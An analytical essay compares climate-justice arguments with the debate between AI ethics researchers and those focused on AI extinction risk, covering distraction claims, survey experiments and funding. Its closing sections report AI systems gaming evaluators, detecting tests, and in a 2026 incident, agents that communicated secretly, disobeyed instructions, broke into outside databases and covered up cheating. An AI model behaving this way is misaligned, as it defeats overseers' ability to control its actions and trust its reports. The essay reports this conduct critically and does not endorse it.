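Whyte sees the same reasoning in climate policy. In the 1990s, a Dutch foundation and Uganda's wildlife authority planted eucalyptus at Mount Elgon to offset emissions from power companies in the Netherlands. According to an account he quotes, the authority violently drove out residents, and rangers killed more than 50 people in 2004. He also quotes an Extinction Rebellion member who said in 2020, "We don't have time to argue about social justice."

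In these cases, people used claims of crisis to excuse injustice, but misuse doesn't make a claim false. Whyte accepts that climate change is serious. He wants people to rebuild relationships of care, consent and reciprocity, and he admits that this takes time and that ecosystems may not recover in the meantime. Someone whose island needs emissions to fall this decade may be unwilling to wait, and many climate-vulnerable peoples speak urgently about their own survival.

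Whyte says his argument may apply to other crises, but it applies unevenly to AI. The Cold War dams and the Ugandan plantation were projects that went ahead and harmed other people, whereas many people in AI safety want companies to stop building something. A pause in training large models would not drive anyone off their land, although it might delay some benefits. Whyte's argument is a stronger objection to a company that says it must build dangerous systems quickly because a less careful rival would otherwise build them first.

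### Who decides what to fear from AI

Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, made an early and widely read version of the complaint in a 2016 New York Times essay, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She listed cases of unequal treatment, such as software used in American courts that wrongly rated black defendants as likely reoffenders about twice as often as white ones. She observed that the loudest people in the debate about superintelligence were affluent white men. She wrote that the biggest threat to them might be an "artificially intelligent apex predator," but "for those who already face marginalization or bias, the threats are here."

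Crawford's remark may explain why a particular group noticed one danger before others, but not whether they were right about it. The fear has since spread well beyond that group. The Nation cites data scientist David Shor's figure that 64% of voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Who gets to decide what to do about it remains an open question.

In March 2023, the industry critics Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell answered the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause. Their 2021 paper, known as "Stochastic Parrots", had warned that ever larger language models repeat the prejudices in their training text and use a great deal of energy. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic images and text so that people can recognise them, but objected that it failed to address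 exploited workers, the mass taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders", and called for the people most affected by AI systems, including migrants and gig workers, to have a say in how governments regulate those systems.

In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues bring the vocabulary of climate politics into this argument. They call for "AI justice" as well as AI safety, and for a just transition to a society that relies more on AI. Trade unions and climate campaigners use "just transition" to mean a shift away from fossil fuels that doesn't leave workers and poor communities to bear the burden. Jecker and her co-authors would start an ethical critique of AI by examining the power of the largest companies, and look for remedies among the communities that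 AI systems harm.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Émile Torres argue that seven overlapping movements drive the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, a system that could do almost any intellectual task. The movements covered by the acronym include effective altruism, longtermism and transhumanism, which aims to use technology to overcome human limits. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to 20th-century eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. In their view, the hope that artificial general intelligence will bring utopia and the fear that it will end humanity come from the same beliefs, and talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps its builders avoid blame for present harm.

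The history explains why many of the same people fund AI laboratories and AI safety research, but it is weak evidence about whether their beliefs are true. Several founders of modern statistics were eugenicists, and their methods still work. The label also groups Yudkowsky, who wants governments to stop the development of more powerful AI, with people who want to speed it up. Gebru and Torres also make a more practical argument that doesn't depend on the history. They point out that engineers can test a system built for a stated task, but nobody can adequately test one meant to do everything. They want companies to build systems of limited scope, which a person worried about extinction could also support.

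### Naming the people responsible

Ord describes protecting the future as "not left or right, not eastern or western" and is wary of assigning blame, whereas climate justice writers start by assigning it. McLaughlin quotes Henry Shue as saying that fossil fuel executives and "callous and corrupt politicians" have largely "wasted the last three decades".

Ord has practical reasons for setting blame aside. Cutting emissions requires cooperation from governments of every kind, and a cause tied to one party can lose everything at the next election. Also, nobody has yet caused an existential catastrophe, so there is no one to blame for one. But warming has already done harm. If the United States and Bangladesh agree to set blame aside, the United States benefits far more because it bears far more responsibility for that harm.

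Whyte quotes Mabel Gergan, Sara Smith and Pavithra Vasudevan, who similarly argue that many stories of apocalypse "escape specific culpability" for colonialism or capitalism by blaming a universal human weakness.

AI ethics researchers object to stories that pit humanity against machines for much the same reason. The radical writer Richard Seymour, quoted by The Nation, argues that treating machines as if they had wills hides the human purposes they serve. The magazine's main example is Lavender. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in 2024 that the Israeli army used this tool to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, and that it usually attacked them at home at night, with their families present. His sources were unnamed intelligence officers, and the army denied using AI to identify terrorists. If his account is accurate, the officers who approved the strikes and the politicians above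 them are to blame.

The contrast is less sharp than the AI ethics camp suggests, because people who fear extinction also blame specific companies. When Coxon left Anthropic, he accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". "Stochastic Parrots" blames some of the same companies for harm they have already done. A company can deserve both kinds of blame, and The Nation asks governments both to nationalise AI companies and to punish people who use AI to commit war crimes.

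### Counting responsibility

Climate justice writers can measure responsibility in tonnes of carbon dioxide, because a tonne has almost the same effect on global temperature wherever it is emitted. This lets anyone compare Germany's emissions with India's, even if they disagree about which year to start counting from. AI harm has no common unit, so nobody can add a wrongly reclaimed benefit to a false match in a police database and calculate a total that a company or country should pay for. Researchers keep databases of AI incidents, but these depend on what journalists and campaigners happen to notice.

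In a single case, however, responsibility is often easier to establish for AI harm than for climate harm. A Dutch parent could name the office that accused her, and investigators could find out how it scored her file. An islander whose house floods cannot trace the water to a particular power station. So AI ethics researchers can often hold a particular institution to account. They have no agreed way to divide the cost of harm worldwide, though, while climate justice writers have a good basis for doing so.

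The two kinds of harm also differ in where they occur. Warming does much of its worst damage in countries that emitted little. The Dutch and British cases happened in rich countries, because automated decisions harm people where institutions use them, and the victims were disproportionately from minorities. Other harms occur in poor countries. Time magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and abuse so that OpenAI could make ChatGPT less toxic. Pollution from data centres affects whoever lives nearby.

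The climate idea of a debt between countries therefore fits only part of the AI dispute. It might help a Kenyan who did badly paid data work for an American company, but it would do little for a black woman in London misidentified by software that her own government chose. Anti-discrimination law would probably help her more.

### The reply that extinction would kill everyone

People who put extinction first have a strong reply to both critiques. Extinction is not a concern only for the rich, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the poor and marginalised too. If the chance of an AI catastrophe really is 1 in 10, a Bangladeshi farmer faces that risk as well as flooding, and a family in Rotterdam still waiting for compensation faces it too. In a catastrophe that left survivors, poor people would probably die in greater numbers, as they already do in floods and storms.

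The reply leaves open who may impose the risk. The head of an AI company who accepts a 10% chance of disaster stands to make a fortune if things go well. The farmer runs the same risk for a much smaller share of the gain, and nobody asked her. This is unfair even if the disaster never comes, and it gives AI ethics researchers their own reason to object to the race for more powerful systems.

The reply also doesn't settle who should bear the burdens of prevention. The people driven off Mount Elgon shared everyone's interest in a stable climate, but they lost their homes to a project meant to protect it. Even if none of the dangers on Ord's list caused an existential catastrophe, rising seas could still make the Maldives uninhabitable, and Maldivians would still have a claim against the countries whose emissions caused the rise.

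## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harm

Maldivians can have a sound claim and still get nothing if foreign governments don't find the time and money to deal with it. Critics in both fields suspect that talk of extinction uses up some of that time and money. Researchers have tested parts of this distraction claim.

### Versions of the claim

Joy Buolamwini, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, argues in her 2023 book *Unmasking AI* that treating hypothetical harms as more important than existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". The extract containing this argument also appeared online as AIPressRoom's *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*. She does not object to preventing AI systems that kill, and suggests that governments adopt the ban on autonomous weapons that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has long sought. She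 adds that companies could show their fear of extinction is genuine by not releasing the tools they think might cause it.

Nancy Jecker and her co-authors, who want "AI justice" as well as AI safety, make a similar complaint about scholars. Their paper *AI and the falling sky* (2024) criticises the rise of "calamity thinking" in academic writing on AI ethics and warns that it pushes other ethical questions aside.

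The suspicion that talk of extinction draws attention from present harm predates ChatGPT. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) reports interviews with experts who thought that stories about superintelligence, while important, might distract the public from more pressing issues. One humanities scholar said that Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark had written "wonderful stories" that were easy to talk about, but that this didn't mean the greatest risk was the one they described.

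Other critics are more concerned about responsibility than funding. The Contrarian's essay *The Other AIs* (September 2026) borrows the writer Dan Davies's term "accountability sink" for anything that lets people pass on responsibility until nobody holds it. It argues that superintelligence is the ultimate example, because talk of what AI might decide to do replaces talk of "what its makers are choosing to do with it right now". Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) goes further and describes the threat of apocalypse as hype that serves to misdirect both opposition and regulation.

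Any of these versions is true only if present harm receives less than it would have if people had talked less about extinction. Nobody can observe what it would have received. If a newspaper ran 100 stories about biased software last year and 150 this year, it might still have run 200 without the extinction stories. Simple counts over time are therefore weak evidence for either side. Experiments are better evidence, as are sudden events that show what happens to an old concern when a new one arrives.

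### Four supposed routes to neglect

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the claim from press articles as an argument with explicit premises. In their version, talk of extinction has four effects that distract from present harm. They asked three questions about each effect.

| Supposed effect | Does it exist? | Does extinction talk cause it? | Would it distract from present harm? |
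|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion | No evidence. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not shown. Money could go to both |
| Technology executives dominate policy debate and ask to regulate themselves | Partly. Academics and civil society groups are prominent too | Unlikely. Tobacco and energy executives had similar influence | It could, but ordinary lobbying would be to blame |
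| Companies steer debate towards future risks | Limited evidence | Doubtful | Somewhat, if they also play down current harm |
| Politicians write laws for future AI | Mostly not, as of 2024 | Doubtful. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In principle |

The causal link is the weak point in every row. ChatGPT's success could have caused both the investment and the fear of extinction, without either causing the other. Swoboda and colleagues also reject the assumption that one concern can gain attention only if another loses it, though they concede that some trade-offs exist. Removing biased material from training data may help people whom a system would otherwise treat unfairly but do nothing to stop a more capable system from escaping control, so an engineer with only a month would have to choose which problem to work on.

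Risto Uuk, one of the co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so the team isn't neutral. Some of its counter-evidence is also poor. In 2024, whistleblowers complained that OpenAI's restrictive agreements kept employees from warning regulators about safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues take this as a sign that the company suppresses discussion of every kind of harm rather than using extinction as a distraction. But a company can silence its staff while its chief executive talks about extinction in public. The third row's claim that industry leaders seldom bring up future risks is also out of date, given the industry's calls for a slowdown in September 2026.

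The analysis shows that the usual argument for the distraction claim fails, but the claim could still be true. An editor with one page to fill, or a student picking a thesis topic, could choose to write about extinction instead of present harm without any influence from executives or politicians.

### Public worry

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the effect on ordinary people directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

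Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, on one of three topics: AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. In the second experiment, they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third experiment used all three questions.

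The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines. The adjusted p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for testing many hypotheses at once. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
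| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

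The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven ratings for immediate harm also rose, whereas distraction should have lowered them. Only one of these increases was statistically significant, so the experiments don't show that extinction talk makes people more worried about immediate harm. In the third experiment, participants in every group thought AI more capable of immediate harm than of existential harm, and more likely to cause it.

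The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A critic could fairly cite it, because the distraction claim predicts that people will judge biased software to be less serious after reading about extinction. But the larger third experiment repeated the question and found a small rise. A calculation from the reported figures suggests that a true drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale would be hard to reconcile with that result.

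Both camps have been tempted to read too much into the study. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes it as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

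Her caution is justified, because people can give every danger the highest rating in a survey, but a parliament has to choose which bills to take up first. People can also stay just as worried about bias while their government stops funding research on it. The experiments measured participants' answers just after they read five headlines, and months of coverage may have a different effect. Participants read only the headlines they were given, so the experiments couldn't show whether an editor would have dropped a story about benefit fraud software to make room for one about extinction.

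Climate researchers have been studying the same problem for longer. In 2006 the psychologist Elke Weber, writing about why global warming did not yet scare people, suggested that they have a "finite pool of worry". She built on a 1991 proposal by Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer that people have limited resources for coping with bad events. A study of farmers in Argentina that Weber co-wrote was consistent with this idea, finding that their worries about politics and about climate moved in opposite directions. If worry is limited in this way, a new fear can displace an old one even when the old danger has not diminished.

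COVID-19 was a severe test of the idea, since few new worries have arrived so suddenly. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed 1,858 British residents about climate change in April 2019 and questioned the same people again in June 2020. In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021), they reported little evidence that concern about climate had fallen. Respondents even rated climate change a bigger threat than COVID-19. Weber herself, with Matthew Sisco and others, later used surveys from the United States, Italy and China and also found that worry about the pandemic had not displaced worry about the climate.

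A pandemic that closed schools and killed millions is much more likely than five headlines to draw attention from other problems. If it didn't reduce worry about climate change, warnings about extinction from AI probably won't either, and they probably haven't made people worry less about biased or abusive AI systems.

It also seems hard to keep people interested in extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups that want stronger rules for AI, concluded that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public mobilisation. They blame people's reluctance to think about death, the difficulty of imagining exponential growth and the lack of connection to people's own lives. Concern rose more when the subject was jobs, relationships and mental health. These groups have an interest in finding messages that work, and they wrote before the alarm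 of September 2026. Still, their results suggest that present harm is an easier subject to campaign on.

### Media space and political attention

Sisco, Weber and colleagues separated a finite pool of worry from a finite pool of *attention*, since people can fear two things at once but can read only one article at a time. They found good evidence for a finite pool of attention. As people's and news outlets' attention to COVID-19 rose, their attention to climate change fell.

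The effect is particularly clear on Twitter, where Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh (2022) found fewer posts about climate change on days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths between 2019 and 2021. The total number of climate posts also fell, although more people were using the site and American wildfires were getting worse. Economic trouble can also draw attention away from climate change. Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen (2010) found that when unemployment rose in an American state, people there searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment".

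So the distraction claim is more plausible for attention than for worry. It is harder to say whether talk of extinction has actually drawn attention from the harm AI systems do now. Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 check by the researcher Erich Grunewald, who found that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms had risen or held steady as warnings of extinction spread that year. But ChatGPT had just increased interest in AI, so searches for its harms might have risen further without the extinction talk. Grunewald's check therefore rules out a collapse in attention but not a smaller loss.

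The years after 2023 offer a rough test in the other direction, because talk of extinction died down. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, March 2026) complains that people had moved on from extinction and started using AI to plan their children's birthday parties. If talk of extinction had been holding back attention to present harm, that attention should then have grown. Some of it did, as chatbots' effects on vulnerable teenagers received a great deal of coverage in 2025. But that coverage followed particular deaths and lawsuits, which would probably have made the news in any year.

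When warnings of extinction from AI returned to the front pages in September 2026, critics of the industry found the timing suspicious. Lennard calls the subject "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She argues that executives spoke up just as Americans of both parties were turning against new data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms. She sets aside whether the executives believe what they say.

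Her examples support the distraction claim less well than she suggests. Opposition to data centres grew despite years of extinction warnings, so those warnings can't have been much of an obstacle. Her argument works better as a prediction that the September alarm will weaken that opposition, though it is too early to tell whether it will. The Contrarian's essay, though as critical as hers, grants that the alarm got more lawmakers talking seriously about regulation and that states and cities had taken new action.

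Climate writers made a different accusation that month, that alarm about AI was drawing attention away from climate change. Leah Stokes, who studies environmental politics at the University of California, Santa Barbara, wrote in mid-September that AI was taking up all of everyone's attention. Harlan reports her view that climate change is the more tangible threat because it is already killing people. She cited the summer's deadly heatwaves in Europe and an ice collapse in Nepal in August.

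Harlan's article appeared as world leaders were meeting at the United Nations. Presidents Trump and Xi, whose countries emit the most greenhouse gases, were expected to discuss AI safety and unlikely to discuss the climate. This is weak evidence that AI safety displaced the climate, because Trump calls climate change a hoax and would probably have kept it off the agenda anyway.

*THE CATASTROPHE WE PREFER TO IMAGINE*, by the environmental writer Margi Prideaux (2026), describes the same contest for attention at a local gathering. A few people were worried about friends in Nepal, while others crowded round a phone to discuss a meme giving AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. Prideaux thinks the floods had faded from the headlines before most people noticed them. But Coxon resigned more than a week after the disaster, and newspapers in rich countries have usually moved on from a distant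 flood by then, whatever else is happening.

Some people thought climate change was taking attention from AI. *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026) appeared in The Spectator Australia four days before Coxon resigned. It complained that when a Russian drone in Ukraine killed three civilians after its onboard chip had chosen the final target, the story got only a few paragraphs in a few places. Over the same weekend, by the article's own "unscientific count", the media carried 156 articles about hosepipe bans. The newsletter writer Jack Hopkins also put AI first, but his *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won't* (2026) says that both problems deserve serious attention and that AI isn't yet being treated with enough urgency.

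These are all impressions, and each writer noticed neglect of the subject they cared about most. The Media and Climate Change Observatory at the University of Colorado has monthly counts of newspaper coverage of climate change going back to 2004, so researchers can check whether September's coverage fell by more than it usually varies.

Even without such a count, extinction talk is more likely to take attention from climate change than from AI's present harms. A lawmaker who becomes alarmed about AI and starts reading will soon come across faked images and biased software, but probably not floods. Climate campaigners can still connect the two subjects through AI's growing use of energy. According to Harlan, Murat Kurum, the Turkish minister who will preside over November's UN climate conference, said that its agenda would include this. The COVID-19 studies suggest that a few weeks of intense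 news about AI probably reduced coverage of climate change, but they give no reason to expect the reduction to outlast the news.

### Money and law

Buolamwini's version of the claim was about resources and legislation, where distraction would do the most damage. Here too, Grunewald found no sign of it in 2023, since organisations working on AI ethics continued to attract funding. Two large pledges also suggest that donors have not abandoned this work. On the first day of that year's international AI Safety Summit in Britain, where extinction was a main subject, the American government announced that ten foundations had pledged more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. In October 2025, a group that included several of the same foundations announced a further $500 million over five years, with democracy, education and workers among its priorities.

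They don't prove that extinction talk helped, either. Foundations give more to anything connected with AI when AI is in the news, and they might have given more money, or given it sooner, without the summit.

The best evidence for distraction comes from Britain. The government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, then renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, but on the most serious risks, such as the use of AI to develop biological weapons. A public body explicitly dropped a present harm to work on a possible catastrophe. But its new priorities also included fraud and child sexual abuse, which are happening now. Ministers preferred security to fairness, and they could have done so without believing that AI might end humanity.

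*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the British House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said, like the critics, that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyber attacks and disinformation. But the article argues that a list of immediate harms drawn up in a rich country can also miss what AI does to people in the global South.

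Governments in the United States have both added and removed rules on present harm and catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues cite President Biden's executive order, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, as a sign that politicians had not forgotten present harm. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but his aim was to remove obstacles for the industry, and the revocation also ended the order's safety-testing rules for the most powerful models. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk in 2024, partly because it overlooked the dangers of smaller models. He signed a narrower bill in September 2025 and, two weeks later, a law meant to protect children from harmful conversations with companion chatbots.

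California passed laws on both present harms and catastrophic risks within a month, and Trump dropped protections against both on a single day. These cases depended on whether the politician wanted to regulate AI at all. The European Union fits the distraction claim somewhat better, because its duties for the most powerful models took effect before most of those for high-risk uses such as hiring. But this order doesn't show that work on the rules for powerful models delayed the others.

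Climate change receives far more money than AI risk. In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, Chatonsky (2026) argues that AI risk is neglected in comparison with climate change. He points to the IPCC, the Paris Agreement, compulsory climate reporting by large companies and hundreds of billions of dollars for mitigation, and finds very little comparable for AI. He admits that the climate effort is still not enough.

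Charitable giving shows the same gap. The ClimateWorks Foundation estimated that foundations and individuals gave between $9.3 billion and $15.8 billion in 2023 to reduce emissions. Donors probably gave AI safety no more than about $200 million that year. Even if all of that money would otherwise have gone to climate work, climate giving would have lost about 2% at most. Donations to AI safety have almost certainly grown since then, but the US government's retreat from climate policy and aid is a much bigger threat to climate budgets than any rival charity.

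AI safety is more likely to have taken money from causes that share its donors. Effective altruists have funded both malaria nets and AI safety research from some of the same budgets, and a donor who moves money from nets to AI safety leaves less for people who are dying now. People at risk of malaria may therefore be the clearest losers, although climate justice writers and AI ethics researchers don't usually mention them when they argue that talk of extinction draws attention from present harm.

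## Evidence, doubt and commercial interest

The case for moving donations from malaria nets to AI safety depends partly on how strong the evidence for an AI catastrophe is. Many people find that evidence weak, and some of them are now told that they are behaving like climate deniers.

### Bregman's comparison

Rutger Bregman, a Dutch historian, argues in his 2026 essay *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* that people on the left, his own side, are retreating from one claim to the next over AI, as climate deniers did. The deniers said that the planet wasn't warming, then that humans weren't the cause, then that the damage would be small, and finally that it was China's fault and too expensive to fix. People on the left, he says, claimed that language models only matched patterns, then that the models couldn't reason, then that no serious business used them, and then that the whole industry was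 a bubble.

His main evidence comes from METR, a research group that measures the longest coding task an AI system can complete, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. By his figures, that length grew from 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours in early 2026. He also corrects the popular statistic that 95% of companies' AI trials brought no measurable return, because the 95% included the 80% of companies that had never run a trial.

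Someone who still insists that AI systems can do nothing useful is ignoring measurements, as climate deniers do. But the dangers Bregman describes are engineered diseases, attacks on power grids, and a small group of owners who no longer need anyone else's work or taxes. He never argues that AI will wipe out humanity, so a reader could accept his whole essay and still put the chance of extinction at one in a million.

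Bregman finds METR's graph of the length of tasks AI systems can complete even scarier than the graph of carbon dioxide that Al Gore showed in his 2006 film, because it climbs much faster. Carbon dioxide traps heat, and climate models can estimate the range of temperatures a given amount would produce. But nobody can convert METR's task lengths into a probability of extinction, because they don't measure what a system would do with its abilities or whether people could stop it.

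The comparison also doesn't fit much of the AI ethics camp. Bregman says Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru were convinced that AI progress would soon stall. But the complaints about prejudice and energy use in "Stochastic Parrots" don't depend on that prediction, and Bregman accepts that both problems are real. The software in the Dutch benefits scandal was far simpler than a modern chatbot. AI ethics researchers can therefore accept every advance on Bregman's list without giving up their complaints.

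A person who doubts that AI will cause human extinction has more in common with scientists who accept human-caused warming but disagree about the worst cases than with people who deny that warming. Human-caused warming is an established finding, which the IPCC calls unequivocal. Climate models reproduce the observed warming only when they include human emissions. The upper atmosphere has also cooled while the air near the ground has warmed, a pattern that greenhouse gases produce and a brighter sun would not. Researchers have established nothing comparable about extinction by AI.

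### The dispute over extreme warming

Kemp, Xu and colleagues asked in *Climate Endgame* (2022) whether warming could cause societies to collapse worldwide or even end humanity, and called the question "dangerously underexplored". They blamed this neglect on the focus on the Paris targets and climate scientists' habit of avoiding drama. They argued that uncertainty is a reason for concern, because temperature forecasts have a "fat tail", meaning that extreme outcomes are more likely than a bell curve would suggest. In one simulation they cite, carbon dioxide levels that the world could approach by 2100 broke up low-lying clouds and added about 8°C of warming. They warned that by 2070 around 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, compared with only 30 million now.

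Kemp and his co-authors proposed research on how warming might kill very large numbers of people through famine, extreme weather, conflict and disease, and asked the IPCC for a special report. They did not estimate the probability of extinction.

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that scientists should study catastrophic outcomes but denied that scientists were neglecting them. About half of the scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on climate impacts referred to the highest-emission pathways, which many researchers already considered implausible. A more realistic high pathway would lead to 2.1–3.5°C of warming by 2100 and reduce world output by roughly 2–15%, while income per person would still more than double in most countries. The three critics also worried that fear can be used to justify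 harmful policies, as when false predictions of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation and China's one-child policy. They applied the distraction claim to climate research too, writing that more emphasis on catastrophe risked "crowding out a needed focus on more plausible futures".

Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, answered that the critics had confused catastrophe with high temperatures, and that moderate warming could be disastrous if societies prove fragile. They listed five stages at which things could go wrong, from emissions to how people respond, and calculated that a 1% chance of catastrophe at each stage gives about a 5% chance overall. The arithmetic is right, but the 1% is an assumption. With 0.1% at each stage, the total would be about 0.5%.

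Evidence has since settled part of the dispute. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) introduce a new set of climate scenarios in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They explain that the emissions in the old worst case "have become implausible", given cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emission trends. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, calculates that the highest new scenario leads to 3.3°C of warming by 2100, compared with 4.7°C for the old highest scenario. In *The Retreat Continues* (2026), Roger Pielke, one of the 2022 critics, also considers the second-highest old pathway implausible. Kemp and his co-authors had based their figure of 2 billion people on that pathway.

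The critics were right about emissions, though *Reply to Burgess et al* had already conceded that such high emissions were unlikely. The rest of the dispute is open. *Climate Endgame* defined extreme climate change as warming of 3°C or more by 2100. Hausfather expects current policies to lead to 2.9°C by then, with a 1 in 4 chance of more than 4°C by 2150. The review *Extinction of the human species* adds that methane from thawing permafrost could still push warming higher. The new scenarios leave out the effects of warming on the societies they describe, so they can't show whether those societies would cope.

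People on both sides accuse their opponents of changing their standards when the evidence changes. The Breakthrough Institute's *Why I Stopped Being A Climate Catastrophist* complains that when forecasts improved, climate advocates moved the point of catastrophe from five degrees to three. Bregman makes the same charge against the other side. Such a shift may reveal something about a person's honesty, but it doesn't settle how dangerous three degrees would be. Politicians can also use doubt about one claim to support doubt about another. Eos' *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario* reports that Trump responded to the news with "GOOD RIDDANCE", but dropping one worst-case scenario doesn't show that climate change is a hoax.

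The argument about extinction by AI is much more like this dispute than like climate denial. Experts disagree about an outcome that nobody has seen, and each side thinks the other is distracting from something important. But climate scientists could settle part of their dispute by measuring solar prices and coal use. AI researchers can measure what systems are able to do, but not the later steps towards extinction. Cheap solar power also made the highest emissions less likely, whereas progress in AI has removed one reason for doubt, that the systems were too weak to be dangerous.

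### What the forecasts rest on

| Claim | Main evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Humans are warming the planet | Physics, temperature records, and models that match the records only if they include human emissions | Nothing that would change the conclusion |
| Warming could cause a global catastrophe | Climate models, past mass extinctions, the collapse of earlier societies | How modern states and food systems would respond |
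| AI could cause human extinction | Expert judgement, arguments about goals and power, misbehaviour in experiments and in real use | Any past case, and a tested theory linking today's misbehaviour to future systems |

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) is the nearest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. More than 100 experts guided the work, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It appeared in February, before the summer's incidents.

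They describe several systems that, like the key-collecting one in Thorstad's paper, learned something other than what their designers wanted. One agent learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when researchers moved the coin, the agent went to the old location. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made a system better at convincing them that its answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Some newer models can tell whether they are in a test or in real use, so a test may not show how they would behave in real use.

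Bengio and his co-authors conclude that current systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks". They find too little evidence to say whether today's misbehaviour would get worse in more capable systems. They say governments therefore face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may establish rules that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

They also give no probability that humans will lose control of AI. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), reported that some experts thought this implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest chance but wanted to prepare because it would be so severe. An earlier version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), warned that expert opinion "cannot replace research". The IPCC also relies on expert judgement, but its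 experts mostly judge measurements and models that other scientists can check. When an AI researcher puts the chance of extinction at 10%, there is usually no calculation for others to check.

The 2026 edition is also narrower than its predecessor, leaving bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to other assessments, such as one by a new United Nations panel. AI ethics researchers could reasonably cite this as an example of present harms getting less attention, although the report still covers fraud, fake intimate images and the effects of AI on jobs.

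### Agents that exceeded their authority

The incidents of summer 2026 gave people in AI safety better examples than a misplaced coin. Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, which the Breakthrough Institute publishes, describe how OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face case communicated secretly on message boards, disobeyed instructions, broke into outside databases and covered up their cheating.

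The two writers have spent much of their careers arguing against predictions of environmental apocalypse, and they are just as sceptical about AI. They attribute the agents' behaviour to training that rewarded undetected cheating. OpenAI then deliberately switched off safeguards that it uses in its products, and gave the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power in a badly secured test environment. The writers see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition.

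The incidents show that AI agents can exceed their authority, cooperate in doing so and hide it, without anyone telling them to, but not that the agents wanted power for its own sake or could have defeated a determined effort to stop them. They also provide little evidence about products with their safeguards switched on. The 2025 safety report defines loss of control as a situation in which people have no clear way to regain it, and the break-in at Hugging Face fell well short of that.

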